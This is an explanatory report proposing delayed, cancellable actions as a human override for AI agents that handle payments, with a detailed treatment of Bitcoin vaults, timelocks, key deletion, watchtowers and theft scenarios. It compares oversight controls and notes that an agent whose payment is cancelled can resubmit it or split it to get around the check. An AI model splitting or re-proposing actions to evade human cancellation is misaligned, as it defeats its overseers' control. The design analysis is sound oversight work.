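# Time-locked, cancellable actions as a human override for AI agents

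## What a delayed, cancellable action is

A delayed, cancellable action is one that an automated system announces in full, holds for a fixed time, and then carries out unless someone with the authority to cancel it does so first. Some organisations that run on blockchains delay changes to their own rules in this way. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes a vault that delays ordinary withdrawals but lets the owner move the coins to a safer wallet at once. The same arrangement could let people override AI agents.

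An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts towards a goal by using other software. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) stress in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, that such systems perform multistep tasks with little human input. An agent has authority over a resource when it can move the money, delete the data or shut down the machine without any further human step. The resource is high-stakes when one wrong action causes a large loss or is hard to undo.

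Agents already have this kind of authority. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash — Carefully*, describes corporate treasury systems that move cash on their own within rules the finance chief sets. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet that tried to tip somebody about $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reports one user's guess that the agent misread a raw number from another program and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439. With a ten-minute delay, somebody watching the transfer might have noticed the error and cancelled it.

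Suppose an agent manages a company's $10 million treasury. At 02:00 the agent proposes to pay $400,000 to a supplier the company has never paid before. The invoice may be genuine or forged, or the agent may have misread the amount. The treasurer could find out with one phone call, but is asleep until 07:00.

### Commitment, delay and the right to cancel

The mechanism has three parts, and it stops working if any of them is missing.

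The commitment fixes what the action will be if it goes ahead, but does not promise that it will. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, illustrates how much detail a payment needs: the person and entity on whose behalf it is made, the account, the payee, the amount, the currency, the execution date and the conditions under which it stays valid. Under that framework, changing any detail requires a new approval, and the agent holds no credential that would let it bypass the check. The same strictness suits a right to cancel. If the agent announced only "settle outstanding invoices", the treasurer would have to decide whether to cancel without knowing the payee, which the agent could still choose later. The executor, the component that holds the bank credentials and makes the payment, therefore has to sit outside the model and reject anything that differs from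 the announcement. A pending action is one that has been announced and fixed but not yet executed.

This report calls the delay between an action's announcement and its execution the cancellation window. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examines how it works in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out. Many DAOs impose a wait between the vote that authorises a change and the change taking effect, during which anyone can inspect the queued transaction. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a delay alone does not stop an unsafe action from eventually executing. Someone also has to notice the problem, and they or someone else must have the power to cancel the action.

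That power is the third part. Without it, the treasurer would know about a loss in advance but be unable to prevent it. The cancellation must also take effect before the window closes, so the owner has to allow time for it to be processed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, gives an example in which an agent submits a $50,000 trade that becomes eligible to execute 64 blocks later (a block is a batch of transactions that a blockchain network adds to its record together). The owner revokes the agent's trading rights after 5 blocks. The network needs about 20 blocks to make the revocation final, so it is final at block 25 and the trade fails. Had the owner acted at block 50, the outcome would have depended on which transaction became final first. On those figures, the owner's last safe moment to cancel is near block 44, and nearly a third of the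 window comes too late.

### What silence does

Under a veto rule, an action proceeds if no one responds, whereas under an approval rule it does not. The trade in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* runs under a veto rule, as does every delayed, cancellable action in the sense used here.

Designs with an approval rule can look almost identical to delayed, cancellable actions, because both show a person an action, a time limit and a way to refuse. If the person doesn't respond, however, a delayed action goes ahead and one that needs approval does not. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a control layer that logs and restrains agents' actions, lets an operator mark certain actions for holding. A human then approves or rejects each held action, and the system treats no answer within a time limit as a rejection. It also charges the agent's resource budget 20% of the reserved cost. *AESP* (2026), a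 payment protocol for agents, queues actions that break its policy for human review and rejects any request that expires, which happens after 30 minutes by default.

When nobody is paying attention, a veto rule therefore lets bad actions through, while an approval rule blocks good ones. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a payment held up waiting for a human can raise liquidity risk (the risk of not having cash where it is due) and make hedging less effective.

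A veto rule can be slower than an approval rule. If the treasurer is at the desk when a good payment is queued at 10:00, an approval rule sends it as soon as the treasurer clicks, perhaps a minute later. A veto rule with a six-hour window sends it at 16:00, unless the design also allows early release. The benefit of the veto rule is that it saves attention, since nobody has to act on the payments that are fine.

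### The $400,000 payment under five controls

Prior approval is one of several related controls. An emergency stop halts the whole agent. A spending limit is a cap that the executor applies automatically. Rollback reverses an action after it has happened. The table shows what happens to the 02:00 payment under each control used alone, with a six-hour cancellation window.

| Control | If nobody does anything | What the treasurer can do at 07:00 |
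|---|---|---|
| Delayed, cancellable action | The executor pays at 08:00 | Cancel this payment |
| Prior approval | The money stays put | Approve or reject, if the request is still open |
| Emergency stop | The executor pays at 02:00 | Halt the agent's later payments |
| Spending limit | The executor pays at 02:00 if the amount fits, and otherwise refuses | Change the limit for later payments |
| Rollback | The executor pays at 02:00 and the supplier keeps the money | Try to get the money back |

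If the payment needed prior approval, with the 30-minute default of *AESP*, the request would lapse at 02:30, and a genuine supplier who needed the money overnight would go unpaid. Approval should also cover only the transaction in question. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may authorise what, describes an agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000 whose larger proposals go to a human. The human's approval lets that one transaction proceed but does not expand the agent's standing permission.

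An emergency stop halts the agent but may not stop a payment it has already requested. *TrustBound* (2026), a paper on closing the books after agents have paid for things, gives the example of a travel business whose hotel-booking agent requests a $200 payment. The payment service authorises it and passes it to the provider, no reply arrives in time, and the business pauses the agent. The payment can still go through, because pausing the agent, revoking its access key or refusing its new requests doesn't cancel permission it has already received. Outstanding authority means signatures, permissions and delegations that have been granted and remain usable. A stop can also block unrelated payments, as when a treasurer halts the agent over one doubtful supplier and holds up the morning's payroll too. Davidovic and Tourpe still see a strong case for such "kill switches" in payments, since errors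 are hard to reverse once a transfer is legally final, but they caution that a badly designed one can become a single point of failure or a tool for somebody who wants to shut the system down.

With a spending limit, a human chooses the limit in advance and doesn't judge each payment. The limit caps the loss but doesn't check whether the supplier exists. Enforcing the cap also takes care, because two payments can each fit the available limit when the bank assesses them but exceed it together, as *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) notes. If the company allowed $500,000 a day and the agent submitted two payments of $400,000 at the same moment, a naive check would pass both. *Provable Authority* deals with this by reserving the amount, $3,800 in its example, before the payment goes out, which reduces the limit available to later requests.

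Rollback depends on other people, especially whoever now has the money. *ActWithin* (2026), a study of wrong payments in delegated batches, cites an audit of the City University of New York in which somebody cashed a cheque before the stop on it took effect, causing a duplicate payment of $544 that the university never recovered. It also cites the payment company Plaid's documentation, under which a payout can be cancelled only before it is submitted to the network.

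The line between rollback and a veto can blur when an action is easy to undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard under which an agent may act first and disclose afterwards, provided the user can still reverse the action, and treats that interval as a window to veto. This seems fine for a restaurant booking. With the $400,000 transfer, the treasurer could object only after the money had moved and would need the supplier's or the bank's help to recover it, whereas the treasurer could cancel a pending transfer without anyone's help.

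A company can combine these controls, and most sensible designs probably would. But a delayed, cancellable action gives a person precise power over one payment and no direct power over the agent. After a cancellation at 07:00, the agent is still running with the same goal and the same access, and at 07:05 it can propose the same payment again or split it into four. It can also do harm through actions that nobody thought to make cancellable. Whether the power to cancel a fixed action amounts to oversight of the agent depends on which actions go through the window, who holds the right to cancel and what that right covers, whether the window is long enough for a person to use well, and whether the software enforces any of this.

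### Signatures, transactions and blocks

Bitcoin has the most exact version of the mechanism. Describing it requires a few terms, which *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) explains clearly.

A private key is a secret number paired with a public key, which its owner can show to anyone. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message and the private key. Anyone can check the signature using only the message and the public key, and the check fails if the message has changed. A signature made on Monday is therefore still valid on Friday, even if the signer has since changed their mind or destroyed the private key.

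A Bitcoin transaction is a signed statement that moves coins. Its inputs point to outputs of earlier transactions, and its own outputs state new amounts and the conditions for spending them, usually a signature that matches a particular public key. An output is unspent until a later transaction uses it. Bitcoin's shared record has no bank-style accounts, so if the treasury held its $10 million in bitcoin, its balance would be the sum of the unspent outputs its keys could spend. A transaction must spend an output in full. To pay a supplier $400,000 from a $1 million output, the treasury would create one output of $400,000 for the supplier and another returning the rest, less a fee, to itself.

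Computers on the network, called miners, gather transactions into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that previous block changes. Adding a block takes a large amount of computation, and the network is designed to add one every ten minutes on average. A transaction gets its first confirmation when a block containing it joins the chain, and another with every block that follows.

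Until the first confirmation, the payer can still sign a second transaction that spends the same output elsewhere. The network will accept only whichever of the two is confirmed first, and only someone with the private key can sign the second.

After confirmation, reversing the payment means redoing the work of its block and of every later block, faster than everyone else extends the chain. The system's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, worked out the odds. Let $p$ be the probability that honest miners find the next block and $q = 1 - p$ the probability that an attacker does. An attacker who is $z$ blocks behind ever catches up with probability

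$$q_z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \le q \\ (q/p)^z & \text{if } p > q \end{cases}$$

Nakamoto then allowed for the blocks an attacker might build in secret while the payee waits. An attacker with 10% of the computing power succeeds about 20% of the time after one block and about once in 4,000 attempts after six, which take roughly an hour. With 30% of the power, the chance is still about 4% after ten blocks. Finality in Bitcoin is therefore probabilistic, and there is none if an attacker controls half the power or more.

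No ordinary company could mount such an attack to retrieve a mistaken payment, and there is no central office it can ask to reverse one. Marino and Juels contrast this with banks, which can often reverse a transfer. But they also note that the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze funds and that the Ethereum network has undone transactions at least once. In Bitcoin, the supplier can return the coins by signing a new transaction, but the company cannot force it to. A right to cancel therefore has to take effect before the coins reach an output that the supplier's key can spend.

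## How a Bitcoin vault delays and cancels a payment

A Bitcoin vault delays withdrawals so that the owner has time to cancel them. To withdraw, the owner moves stored coins into an output that the everyday wallet can spend only after a delay. Until the delay ends, the owner can cancel the withdrawal by sending the coins to a recovery wallet. As under any veto rule, the withdrawal can go ahead if the owner does nothing.

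Möser, Eyal and Sirer proposed vaults in *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016). A covenant restricts how coins may be spent, as well as who may spend them. *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) describes a version in which each vault has a vault key and a recovery key. Anyone spending with the vault key must wait for a period the owner chose in advance, such as 24 hours. A thief who expects the owner to recover the coins during that period has less reason to steal the vault key.

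That design needed a new instruction in Bitcoin's script language, which is used to set the conditions for spending an output. Changing Bitcoin's rules takes wide agreement and usually years. *Bitcoin vaults with anti-theft recovery/clawback mechanisms* (Bishop, 2019), a message to Bitcoin's developer mailing list, showed how to build a vault from existing Bitcoin features. The vault uses a relative timelock to create the delay, and pre-signed transactions, which the owner signs in advance and stores so they can be broadcast later without a new signature.

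### A clock that starts at the withdrawal

A relative timelock prevents anyone from spending coins until a set time after the network confirms the transaction that created them. Two Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), the numbered documents in which developers specify changes to Bitcoin, together define this rule.

Every input of a Bitcoin transaction carries a 32-bit number called the sequence field. Its original purpose was apparently to let a payer replace an unconfirmed transaction with a newer version, which never worked properly. Friedenbach, BtcDrak and colleagues (2015), in *BIP 68*, gave the field a new meaning in transactions of version 2 or later. Counting bits from zero:

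- Bit 31 switches the timelock off when it is 1.
- Bit 22 sets the unit: 0 for blocks, 1 for steps of 512 seconds.
- Bits 0 to 15 hold the length of the delay.

Sixteen bits can hold numbers up to 65,535, which allows a delay of about 1.25 years when counted in blocks at ten minutes each, or about 1.06 years when counted in 512-second steps. The step is 512 seconds because that is a power of two close to the 600 seconds a block should take, so the two units cover a similar range. A one-day delay is 144 blocks or 169 steps. The steps add up to 24 hours and two minutes, while the blocks take only roughly a day because they arrive irregularly.

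Under *BIP 68* alone, a delay applies only if the signer includes it in the transaction, so someone with the key could sign another transaction with no delay. *BIP 112* (BtcDrak, Friedenbach and Lombrozo, 2015) therefore added an instruction, CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY, that lets an output's script require a minimum delay before the output can be spent. The instruction compares a number in the script with the sequence field of the input spending the output. The spend fails if the field's value is smaller, gives the delay in the other unit or has the timelock switched off.

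If the script requires a delay of 144 blocks, a thief who writes 100 in the sequence field fails the script check. Writing 144 passes the check, but *BIP 68* keeps the transaction out of every block until the output is 144 blocks old. An output confirmed in block 1,000 can be spent in block 1,144 at the earliest.

The waiting output doesn't exist until somebody starts a withdrawal and the network confirms it. Even if coins have sat in a vault for three years, the next withdrawal therefore still takes the full 144 blocks. Bishop points out that the delay has to be relative because nobody knows at set-up when the owner will want the money.

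An absolute timelock, which expires on a fixed date or at a fixed block, would fail here because it can expire before a theft begins. If the treasury locks the ordinary withdrawal path in January until 1 March, the treasurer can't make an ordinary withdrawal in February, and on 2 March a thief can move the coins into the waiting output and straight out again, leaving no time to cancel. BtcDrak and colleagues draw the same contrast using a payment that Alice can collect unless Bob shows that she used a version they had agreed to discard. A 24-hour relative timelock always gives Bob 24 hours to claim the money, but if the lock expires on 15 December, Alice can wait until the 16th and leave him no time.

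### Signing the exits and destroying the key

The timelock protects coins once they reach the waiting output. The vault must also force coins through that output, or a thief with the right key could spend them directly from storage. A deleted-key covenant enforces this by having the owner sign the only permitted transactions and then destroy the signing key.

*Bitcoin Covenants* (2020), by Swambo, Hommel, Bishop and a fourth author, analysed this technique. The same four built a full custody procedure on it in *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults*. The procedure uses an active wallet for everyday payments and a recovery wallet whose keys are kept on offline devices in separate places and used only in emergencies. Another set of offline devices, the vault wallet, creates temporary keys and later stores the pre-signed transactions. Setting up one vault of 10 BTC goes roughly as follows.

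1. The vault devices create fresh temporary keys.
2. A computer drafts a deposit transaction, which will move 10 BTC from the active wallet to an output that only the temporary keys can spend. Nobody broadcasts it yet.
3. The computer drafts two more transactions. The withdrawal transaction spends the deposit and creates the waiting output. The recovery transaction spends the waiting output and pays the recovery wallet.
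4. A person checks the details on a device's screen, and the vault devices sign both transactions and store copies.
5. The devices delete their temporary keys.
6. The owner gives the withdrawal transaction's identifier to a watchtower, a service that watches for unexpected withdrawals and raises an alarm or triggers recovery.
7. The active wallet signs the deposit transaction and broadcasts it. The vault takes effect when the network confirms the deposit.

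The order of these steps matters. If the owner funded the vault before deleting the keys, anyone who got hold of them could send the coins anywhere. If the devices deleted the keys before storing the signed transactions, nobody could ever move the coins. In this order, a failure before the last step wastes some time but leaves the 10 BTC in the active wallet.

The withdrawal transaction has to use an identifier computed from the deposit's contents to refer to a deposit that isn't on the blockchain yet. In Bitcoin's older transaction format, the identifier depended partly on the signatures, which outsiders could alter in some details without any key. A changed identifier would have made every later transaction useless. The newer Segregated Witness format leaves signatures out of the identifier, so the owner can sign the whole chain of transactions before broadcasting any of them.

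This is the waiting output's script, simplified from the custody paper, with a delay of 144 blocks:

```
IF
    144 CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY DROP      # wait 144 blocks
    2 active1 active2 active3 3
    CHECKMULTISIG                     # then any 2 of 3 active keys
ELSE
    3 temp1 temp2 temp3 3
    CHECKMULTISIG                     # no wait, all 3 temporary keys
ENDIF
```

The spender chooses a branch by supplying a 1 or a 0. The lower branch has no delay and accepts any transaction signed with the temporary keys. The devices signed only one transaction for that branch, which sends the coins to the recovery wallet, and then deleted the keys so that no others could be signed. To cancel a withdrawal, the owner broadcasts that stored transaction. The owner needs the recovery wallet's keys only later, to spend the recovered coins.

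Each signature covers a single deposit of a specific amount, so Bishop insists that the owner fund a vault only once, with exactly the planned sum. If somebody sends another 5 BTC to the same address, no stored transaction can spend them and no key exists to sign a new one. In the custody paper's design, outsiders pay the active wallet because a customer might reuse an old address.

In Bishop's original version, a cancelled withdrawal can go back into a new vault with the same rules, from which the owner can try again. The owner has to sign the transactions in advance, starting from the last, because each one must contain details of what follows it. Bishop confirmed that this limits how often a vault can be refilled. The owner fixes the number at set-up, and Bishop suggested planning for a century or more, with a few thousand pre-signed transactions. The last transaction in the chain destroys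 the coins, so that an owner who is losing to a persistent thief can at least keep the thief from getting the money.

The withdrawal transaction commits the owner to less than the treasury's pending payment did. It fixes which coins will move, how many, and which wallet will control them after the delay, but it doesn't name a payee. Wang notes in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, published by MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, that with no fixed destination, a theft looks the same as a genuine withdrawal until the coins leave the active wallet. The owner can check whether they started the withdrawal, but not whether the coins are going to the right supplier. Writing a destination into the transactions at set-up would let the owner check the supplier too, but the vault could then pay only that address.

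### What deletion achieves and whom it convinces

Once the temporary keys are gone, not even the owner can sign another transaction that spends the deposit, but the stored signatures stay valid. A thief who steals a pre-signed transaction can only broadcast it early and learn some private information about addresses and amounts, whereas a thief with an ordinary private key can sign any payment.

All this depends on the key having been deleted, which one party generally can't prove to another. A device can display a message that it has deleted the key even if a copy exists elsewhere. The Bitcoin network checks signatures and timelocks, but it can't detect how many copies of a key exist.

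Bishop at first thought this ruled the method out for groups, since no member would trust another to delete the shared secret. Todd (2019), in a reply in the same thread, suggested giving each member a separate key and having each delete their own. Under an $m$-of-$n$ rule, any $m$ of $n$ keys can sign. If $d$ members really delete theirs, at most $n-d$ keys survive, and the covenant holds as long as that is too few to sign:

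$$n-d<m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\ge n-m+1$$

If three of five signatures are required, three members must delete their keys to prevent further signing. If all five are required, one honest deletion is enough, so a member who wants certainty can take part and delete their own key without having to trust the others. Bishop accepted this point. An insurer or auditor could take part in the same way.

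Spreading the keys over several devices gives a single owner the same protection against one bad device. Swambo and colleagues recommend devices from different manufacturers, so that a single piece of malware or a tampered supply chain is unlikely to compromise them all. They also write that an $m$-of-$n$ scheme can survive the recovery of up to $n-m+1$ deleted keys, which seems to be a slip. In a three-of-five scheme, that would be three keys, which is enough to sign, so the limit should be $m-1$. Adding devices also keeps every temporary key alive for longer, because the devices have to exchange messages before signing, and any participant can prolong the exposure of the others' keys by stalling.

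Deleting a key completely from a chip is difficult. Overwriting defeats ordinary file-recovery software, but some memory cells keep a faint trace of their old contents that a laboratory may be able to read. Physically destroying the device is the surest method, but it is expensive if each vault uses up a signing device. Swambo and colleagues suggest signing a batch of vaults on a cheap smart card and then destroying the card. They also discuss schemes in which a device fills its entire memory with known data and computes a result from it to show that nothing else remains, though this would not rule out a copy of the key made earlier.

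### Watching for withdrawals

The owner's computer may be off during the delay, or a thief may control it, so the custody paper requires the watchtower. The watchtower runs several full Bitcoin nodes, which are computers that independently check every transaction, and keeps several separate channels to the owner. Only one node has to detect the withdrawal and get a message to the owner.

A notifying watchtower alerts the owner to every withdrawal, including the owner's own, and the owner decides whether to cancel it. A responding watchtower also holds copies of the recovery transactions and broadcasts one when it detects a withdrawal that the owner hasn't announced to it in advance, so it can act while the owner is asleep. But whoever controls this watchtower can also block legitimate withdrawals, although the coins would still go only to the recovery wallet.

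The watchtower may not detect a theft until the withdrawal transaction appears in a block, because a thief can send it privately to a miner. The full delay still remains at that point, since the relative timelock starts counting from that block. Swambo and colleagues recommend watching the deposit outputs as well as the expected transaction identifiers, because a thief who somehow recovered the temporary keys could spend a deposit through a transaction with an unexpected identifier.

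The owner must notice the theft early enough for the recovery transaction to be confirmed before the active wallet's branch opens. If the withdrawal is confirmed in block 1,000, the last safe block for the recovery transaction is 1,143. From block 1,144, a thief with the active wallet's keys can compete for the same output. Miners favour transactions that pay higher fees, and the owner may have signed the recovery transaction years earlier with a fee that is now too low for prompt confirmation.

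The custody paper solves this with a form of signature that lets the owner add coins later to raise the fee. This requires a separate fee wallet, and a thief who gets into that wallet can hinder cancellations without accessing the vault. Bishop considered signing copies at many different fees, which might produce a few hundred megabytes of transactions, but thought other methods made that unnecessary.

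### One hundred bitcoin in ten vaults

Suppose the treasury keeps 100 BTC in ten vaults of 10 BTC, each with a delay of 144 blocks. It withdraws from one vault at a time and spends those coins before opening the next. Withdrawing all 100 BTC then takes at least 1,440 blocks, or about ten days, ignoring fees and assuming that the active wallet is otherwise empty and the recovery wallet is secure.

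The one-at-a-time rule is the treasury's policy, and Bitcoin doesn't enforce it. Each vault's delay runs separately, so if somebody broadcasts all ten withdrawal transactions in the same hour, all ten waiting outputs become spendable the next day.

A thief who steals a stored withdrawal transaction can broadcast it, which moves 10 BTC into the waiting output, but has no key to spend the coins from there. The watchtower raises the alarm, and the treasurer sends the coins to the recovery wallet. The treasury loses nothing but has to set up new vaults. Even if everyone misses the alarm, the coins become spendable only by the treasury's own active wallet.

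**A thief steals the active wallet's keys.** A sensible thief waits for the treasurer to make an ordinary withdrawal. The watchtower reports the withdrawal, and the treasurer recognises it and lets the delay run. In block 1,144, the thief tries to get a transaction confirmed before the treasurer's payment. The treasury can lose 10 BTC, but it then knows about the theft and can move the other 90 to the recovery wallet. If all 100 BTC had been in a single vault, the treasury could have lost everything.

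Bishop raised this problem a few hours after posting the original proposal and called it one of the scheme's biggest. The right to cancel remains throughout, but nobody has a reason to use it. Bishop knew of no way under the existing rules to make a thief reveal a stolen key before spending with it, so he recommended limiting each withdrawal to a small percentage of the funds.

A thief who has both the active keys and the stored transactions does best to wait for a genuine withdrawal, steal it, and immediately broadcast the other nine stored transactions, hoping to overwhelm the treasury's response. The treasury then has 144 blocks to get nine recovery transactions confirmed. If it does, the loss is still 10 BTC.

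**A thief disables the watchtower.** This alone gains the thief no coins. It also doesn't help a thief who has only the active keys, because that theft relies on a withdrawal the treasurer expected anyway. But a thief who has the active keys and all ten stored withdrawal transactions can broadcast all ten, wait a day without raising an alarm, and take 100 BTC.

**The treasury loses its stored transactions.** If every copy of one vault's withdrawal transaction is lost, that vault's 10 BTC can never move again. Losing the withdrawal transactions for all ten vaults would permanently freeze the full 100 BTC. The recovery transactions can't help, because they spend the waiting output, which only the withdrawal transaction can create. If the treasury loses only the recovery transactions, it can still withdraw but can't cancel a withdrawal.

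With $R$ copies on separate devices, the treasury survives the loss of $R-1$ of them, but a thief needs to reach only one. Swambo and colleagues give priority to avoiding loss, which seems right, because loss can be irreversible, while the theft of a copy causes a scare. Checking that a device still has its copy is awkward, because if the device shows the signed transaction, a compromised computer could broadcast it. Swambo and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof of possession that reveals nothing else, but they knew of no working implementation.

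More and smaller vaults would reduce the 10 BTC loss further. They would also cost more in transaction fees and require more signing sessions.

### The threat model and its worst cases

The custody paper's threat model assumes that the owner sets everything up correctly and that the operators are honest and make no mistakes. It allows for the ordinary computer being compromised, but excludes social engineering, fatigue and other human error, and leaves malicious insiders to future research. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a treasurer who withdraws 10 BTC because of a forged invoice.

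Within those limits, Swambo and colleagues describe eight catastrophic cases, which the table puts in terms of the ten vaults.

| What the attacker has | How the theft works | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery wallet keys | Wait for the owner to recover coins, then take them | Whatever the owner recovers before noticing |
| Recovery wallet keys and recovery transactions | Wait for a withdrawal, cancel it, and take the coins | 10 BTC each time, or all 100 if the owner then freezes the rest |
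| Recovery wallet keys and withdrawal transactions | Start withdrawals so that the alarmed owner cancels them | Up to 100 BTC |
| Recovery wallet keys and both sets of transactions | Start every withdrawal, cancel it at once, and take the coins | Up to 100 BTC, depending on who wins the race |
| Recovery wallet keys and the watchtower | Raise a false alarm so that the owner moves everything to safety | Up to 100 BTC |
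| Active wallet keys, withdrawal transactions and the watchtower | Withdraw everything unseen and wait a day | 100 BTC |
| Enough temporary keys that survived deletion | Sign new transactions straight from the deposits | Up to 100 BTC, if the owner loses the race |
| Enough surviving temporary keys and the watchtower | Do the same unseen | 100 BTC |

If an attacker holds the recovery wallet's keys, cancelling a withdrawal sends the coins to the attacker. An owner who suspects this should hold back the recovery transactions, let the delay run out, and move the coins into new vaults with a new recovery wallet. To choose correctly, the owner must work out within a day which of the two wallets the attacker has broken into. If the temporary keys survive, the owner has no delay to use, because the attacker never touches the waiting output.

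Each of these cases requires either a failed deletion or a breach of the most protected wallet, except the one that combines the active keys, the stored transactions and the watchtower. The paper's main defence is to keep these components on different devices and in different places, so that one break-in doesn't expose two of them. The paper describes theft from the active wallet as the most likely attack but gives no probabilities for any of the cases. The analysis shows how much a given breach could cost, which helps in deciding how to divide the funds, but it can't show how safe a vault is overall.

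Software for the scheme has also lagged behind the design. Bishop released a prototype in 2020 under the username kanzure, and its instructions (kanzure, 2020, *python-vaults*) warn against using it with real money. Bishop had tested it on only about 50 vaults and thought it needed many thousands before real use. The prototype didn't delete keys securely, and its watchtower was only a sketch. Swambo's doctoral thesis, *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2022), describes a more complete deleted-key system called Ajolote, in which either the user or automated watchtowers can reject a withdrawal during the delay.

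### A vault without key deletion

People are reasonably nervous about destroying a key and then depending on a stored file. Tetrud (2023), in *Wallet vaults with pre-signed transactions but no ephemeral keys*, described a version that avoids destroying a key. The owner keeps coins at an address that requires signatures from all three of its keys, and pre-signs a withdrawal with each possible pair of keys. Each of the three stored transactions lacks a different signature, so any one key can complete a withdrawal.

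The withdrawal sends the coins to an interim address. From there, the spender must wait a month with one key or a week with two, but can move the coins immediately with all three. A thief who finds one key and the stored transactions can start a withdrawal but must then wait a month. The owner can move the coins first, using the other two keys after a week or all three immediately.

Because the keys are kept, the three together can always move the coins, even if the stored transactions are lost. But anyone who gathers all three can also bypass the vault. The scheme restrains someone with one or two keys, whereas deleting keys also restrains an owner who has everything. This may be enough for a company worried about burglars, but it offers less protection against somebody pressuring or deceiving the people who hold the keys.

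Antoine Poinsot, a developer who replied to Tetrud, said the design was essentially a simple form of an existing system, Revault, and raised two objections. First, before completing the withdrawal transaction, the owner must be sure that every watchtower has received the cancelling signature, which is hard to confirm from a laptop that may be compromised. Second, watchtowers can apply rules to the withdrawal, such as a maximum amount during working hours, but not to the payment that follows it. Revault can check the payment with extra servers that add their own signatures, which Poinsot considered far from ideal.

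*Building a vault using blinded co-signers* (Halseth, 2025) announced a prototype that also relies on co-signing servers. The servers sign a transaction without learning much about it, and the owner supplies a cryptographic proof that the transaction obeys a policy fixed in advance. Wang still rates pre-signed transactions as the most practical way to build a vault under Bitcoin's current rules, but calls them inconvenient. Several proposed instructions would have the network enforce the covenant itself, which would remove the need to delete a key.

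## Choosing the permitted actions in advance

An enumerated action is one whose details the owner fixes before use. In a pre-signed vault, for example, the owner has to decide on every permitted transaction before depositing any coins. A frozen-on-request action gets its details when somebody requests it, and nobody can then change them during the cancellation window.

The two designs protect against different failures. If a treasury writes one supplier's address into a vault's transactions at set-up, a thief can't send the coins anywhere else, even if nobody is watching. If the treasurer instead chooses the payee when making each payment, the vault can pay any supplier. But a thief with the treasurer's key can also choose a payee, and then somebody has to notice and cancel the payment before the window closes.

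### What it costs to fix everything beforehand

*BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023) lists the drawbacks of pre-signed vaults. Two are the need to delete keys and to keep the signed transactions forever. Most of the others come from fixing the details in advance.

Suppose the treasury with ten vaults of 10 BTC has to pay a supplier 13 BTC. It must open two vaults and withdraw 20 BTC, which leaves 7 BTC in the active wallet, where a thief with that wallet's keys can take them immediately. Putting the 7 BTC back requires a new vault with new temporary keys, signatures and backups. Every deposit also needs a new vault, so a company that receives coins daily must either create one each day or let the coins build up in the active wallet.

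At set-up, the owner also has to choose how to pay fees and which address the coins will pass through on their way to a payee. The owner probably doesn't know yet who that payee will be. Reusing a vault address loses coins, and O'Beirne and Sanders point out that a custodian can't stop customers from reusing a deposit address.

A proposed Bitcoin instruction, CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY (CTV), would remove the temporary keys but keep most of these limits. Rubin (2020), in *BIP 119*, defines it through a hash of the spending transaction. Leaving out a field that matters only for older kinds of input, the hash is

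$$h=\mathrm{SHA256}\left(v \,\Vert\, t \,\Vert\, n_{\text{in}} \,\Vert\, S \,\Vert\, n_{\text{out}} \,\Vert\, O \,\Vert\, i\right)$$

where $\Vert$ joins the fields end to end. Here $v$ is the transaction's version, $t$ its absolute timelock, $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ the numbers of inputs and outputs, $S$ a hash of the inputs' sequence fields, $O$ a hash of the outputs, and $i$ the position of the input being spent. The owner puts $h$ in the script that guards the coins, and the network rejects any spend with a different hash. Since $O$ covers every amount and every receiving script, changing the payee or the sum by the smallest unit makes the transaction invalid.

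The owner can rebuild the permitted transactions from a few parameters instead of guarding stored files, but must still know nearly all their details when creating the output. Rubin gives the example of an address that forwards exactly 1 BTC to cold storage. If somebody sends it less than 1 BTC, the coins freeze permanently, because the inputs can't cover the fixed output. If somebody sends more, the miner collects the excess as a fee.

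In a debate summarised in January by the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2026), one developer suggested that every template require at least two inputs, so that the owner could top up an underfunded output with other coins. Others replied that this fix has limits, and that the danger arises only when the template is the sole way to spend the coins. A vault with a separate recovery path would avoid it. Greg Maxwell, a longtime Bitcoin developer, saw the problem as a reason to avoid this whole class of covenants.

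Templates can lead to further templates, but only finitely many times. A template that eventually led back to itself would have to contain its own hash, which nobody can construct. Bishop's pre-signed vaults have a similar limit.

### Freezing the payment at the moment of request

*BIP 345* proposed two more instructions, OP_VAULT and OP_VAULT_RECOVER, which would work with CTV to let the owner choose the payee at withdrawal. Both instructions use Taproot, a Bitcoin feature that lets an output commit to several alternative scripts, any one of which can authorise a spend. A vault output has a recovery script and a trigger script. The trigger script contains a public key, the length of the delay and a script with a gap for the payment details.

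Suppose a vault holds 10 BTC with a delay of 144 blocks, and the treasurer wants to pay a supplier 4 BTC.

1. The treasurer drafts the payment, computes its template hash, and signs a trigger transaction that includes the hash.
2. The trigger transaction puts 4 BTC into a waiting output and returns 6 BTC to the vault under the original scripts. The network checks that all 10 BTC have gone to those two places, so the fee must come from other coins.
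3. The network also checks that the waiting output has the same scripts as the vault, with one exception. The trigger script has become an instruction to wait 144 blocks and then allow only the transaction with the announced hash.
4. Until the payment confirms, the owner can use the unchanged recovery script to send the 4 BTC to the recovery wallet.
5. After 144 blocks, anyone with a copy of the payment can broadcast it. It needs no further signature, because it is the only transaction the script will accept.

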